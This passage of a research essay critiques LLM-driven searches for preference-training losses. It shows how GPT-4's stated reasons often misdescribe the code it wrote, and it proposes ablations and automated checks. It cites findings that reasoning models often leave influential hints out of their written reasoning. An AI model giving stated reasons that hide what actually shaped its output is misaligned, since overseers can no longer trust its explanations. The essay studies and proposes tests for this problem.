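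The eleventh proposal was supposed to give more weight to the model's recent decisions. Its code gives the last pair in a batch a weight of 1, the one before it 0.9, and so on. But the program computes all the log-probabilities in a batch with the same version of the model, so no pair is more recent than another. With two pairs per GPU, the loss is practically DPO with slightly uneven weights. GPT-4's response cited a "slight increase in fitness" as a reason to think that emphasizing recent samples could help. The increase was apparently over the eighth proposal, which scored 0.003 less, a difference equal to half a point on one of 160 answers. GPT-4 then made the weights depend on whether the model orders a pair correctly, which produced PADLL, the best loss in the log. PADLL's name still includes the word "decay" from the earlier idea, although nothing in the loss decays.

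The last proposal in the log went wrong in a more basic way. GPT-4 wanted to tie the loss to the model's certainty and multiplied a logistic loss by the average change from the reference model:

```
change = (abs(chosen - chosen_ref) + abs(rejected - rejected_ref)) / 2
loss = change * -logsigmoid(0.05 * (chosen - rejected))
```

At the start of training, the model equals the reference, so the change is 0 and the loss is 0, its lowest possible value. Suppose the reference model gives both answers the same log-probability. Preference training should raise the chosen answer's log-probability and lower the rejected one's, but moving each by 1 in that direction increases the loss to 0.64. Moving each by 10 increases it to 3.13, and the loss starts to fall only when each has moved by more than about 11. Training with this loss should therefore leave the model almost where it began. The fitness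 of 7.331, the second-lowest in the log, may be close to the starting model's score.

An accurate reading of the code matters most when GPT-4 chooses which ideas to drop. It dropped label smoothing after a faulty implementation, and it attributed the seventeenth proposal's poor score to margins. Those margins are negligible, and they have the wrong sign because they reduce the required separation between the chosen and rejected answers. The code also scored the chosen and rejected answers in two separate terms, a larger change that GPT-4's comment doesn't mention.

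### Whether the reasons drive the proposals

An explanation can be wrong about the loss and still accurately describe how the model came to propose it. GPT-4 may have written the decaying weights because it had recent decisions in mind. In the DiscoPOP search, it had to write the reason before the code, and the code usually contains the technique named in the reason. This suggests that the reasons influence the proposals, but we can't tell from the log whether the reasons leave out other influences.

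Experiments on other tasks suggest that a model's stated reasons for a loss might omit something that influenced it. *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) added hints to multiple-choice questions and looked at cases where a hint changed the model's answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its written reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. The percentages don't carry over to loss searches because the hints were planted in test questions, but the experiments show that a plausible explanation can omit something that changed the output.

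In a loss search, the template and the opening losses could be influences of this kind. GPT-4 often justified its next step by the latest score. But Huang and colleagues' study of prompts for writing optimizers found that example code had much more influence per token than the fitness value. That study used different models and a different search loop, so its result is only a reason to test directly whether the same is true in a loss search.

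Such a test would take little compute because it needs no inner training runs. Researchers could stop the model after the "thought" field, replace the named technique with another one and let the model write the code. If the code followed the new text, the written reason would be affecting the code. They could also swap two fitness values in the history and check whether the proposals changed and, if so, whether the stated reasons mentioned the scores.

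### Written reasons as memory

The path to PADLL suggests that even an inaccurate reason could help a search. The false idea about recent decisions led GPT-4 to try unequal weights, and one version of them then scored well on fitness. Several systems therefore store reasons or lessons for later proposals. But removing GPT-4's earlier reasons from the history made little difference in Lu and colleagues' small image experiment.

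Written diagnoses are a central part of POISE, but Xia and colleagues report no experiment without them, so their contribution can't be determined from the search results. Of 33 selected parents that scored below GRPO, 27 (82%) later had a descendant that scored above it, but a rate this high could occur without any learning from the diagnoses. In the search, 24 of the 63 variants beat GRPO. If every descendant were drawn at random from all 63, a parent with four descendants would have an 85% chance of at least one that beat GRPO.

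The paper also gives conflicting explanations for GRPO's weakness on hard problems. In one passage it blames wrong answers for diluting the signal from rare correct ones, and in another it blames rare correct answers for causing sudden, overly large updates. GRPO's formula fits only the second explanation, since a lone correct answer already gets the largest advantage possible in its group. The proposed remedy, AV-GRPO, was nevertheless meant to make such updates stronger, although its scaling is mostly the same as GRPO's. Its "analytic variance" then entered the archive as a successful mechanism for later proposals to build on. Xia and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations are hypotheses and that they haven't isolated the cause of each gain.

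RLDiscover keeps a similar record, an "insight library" of notes on what worked and what failed in earlier rounds. None of Li and colleagues' ablations, experiments that remove one part of a system, removes the library alone. Skipping the first phase of the search also removes the notes from that phase, so the effect of the notes can't be separated from the effect of the phase. A note could also credit an improvement to code that never runs, like the unused DQN code, which would send later proposals in a useless direction.

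The closest evidence that written diagnoses help comes from Zhao and colleagues' unlearning experiment, where a model succeeded more often when it had its own diagnoses of its errors. But each program there either passed its tests or failed, so the model had a definite error to explain. A loss search gives the model a noisy score, so sometimes there is no definite error to explain.

An ablation for losses should include a version with shuffled notes, where each candidate loss is paired with another candidate's diagnosis. If the search did equally well with correct and shuffled notes, the model would be benefiting from extra ideas in the prompt rather than from understanding earlier results. A version without notes would show whether those ideas help.

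### Checking a proposed loss

Most of these errors are easy to find. The first step, which a program can do before any training, is to plot the loss and its slope over a range of ρ at several values of β. Checking the slope at the starting point would have flagged the faulty label smoothing and the certainty loss. It would also have flagged LRML, so a strange slope should prompt a closer look rather than automatic rejection. For losses such as DBAQL and AQFL, the plot also has to vary the other pair in the batch.

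The next step is to remove one part of the loss at a time and compare the outputs on random inputs. Co-Reyes and colleagues' program made a similar comparison to find duplicate formulas. This check would have immediately exposed DBAQL's unused quantile and AQL's nearly constant one. It should call the function exactly as the training program does, because otherwise branches that training never uses, like those in the DQN programs, will seem to matter. Testing a part that does change the output requires new training runs without it, ideally with several seeds. This is the only check that takes much computation.

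Claims about scores are easy to check against the log, and the search program could prevent many of the errors in them. It could report that a fitness of 7.709 is 0.178 below DPO's, instead of giving only the fitness. It could also report how much two runs with the same loss typically differ, so that the proposer doesn't build its next idea on a gain of 0.003.
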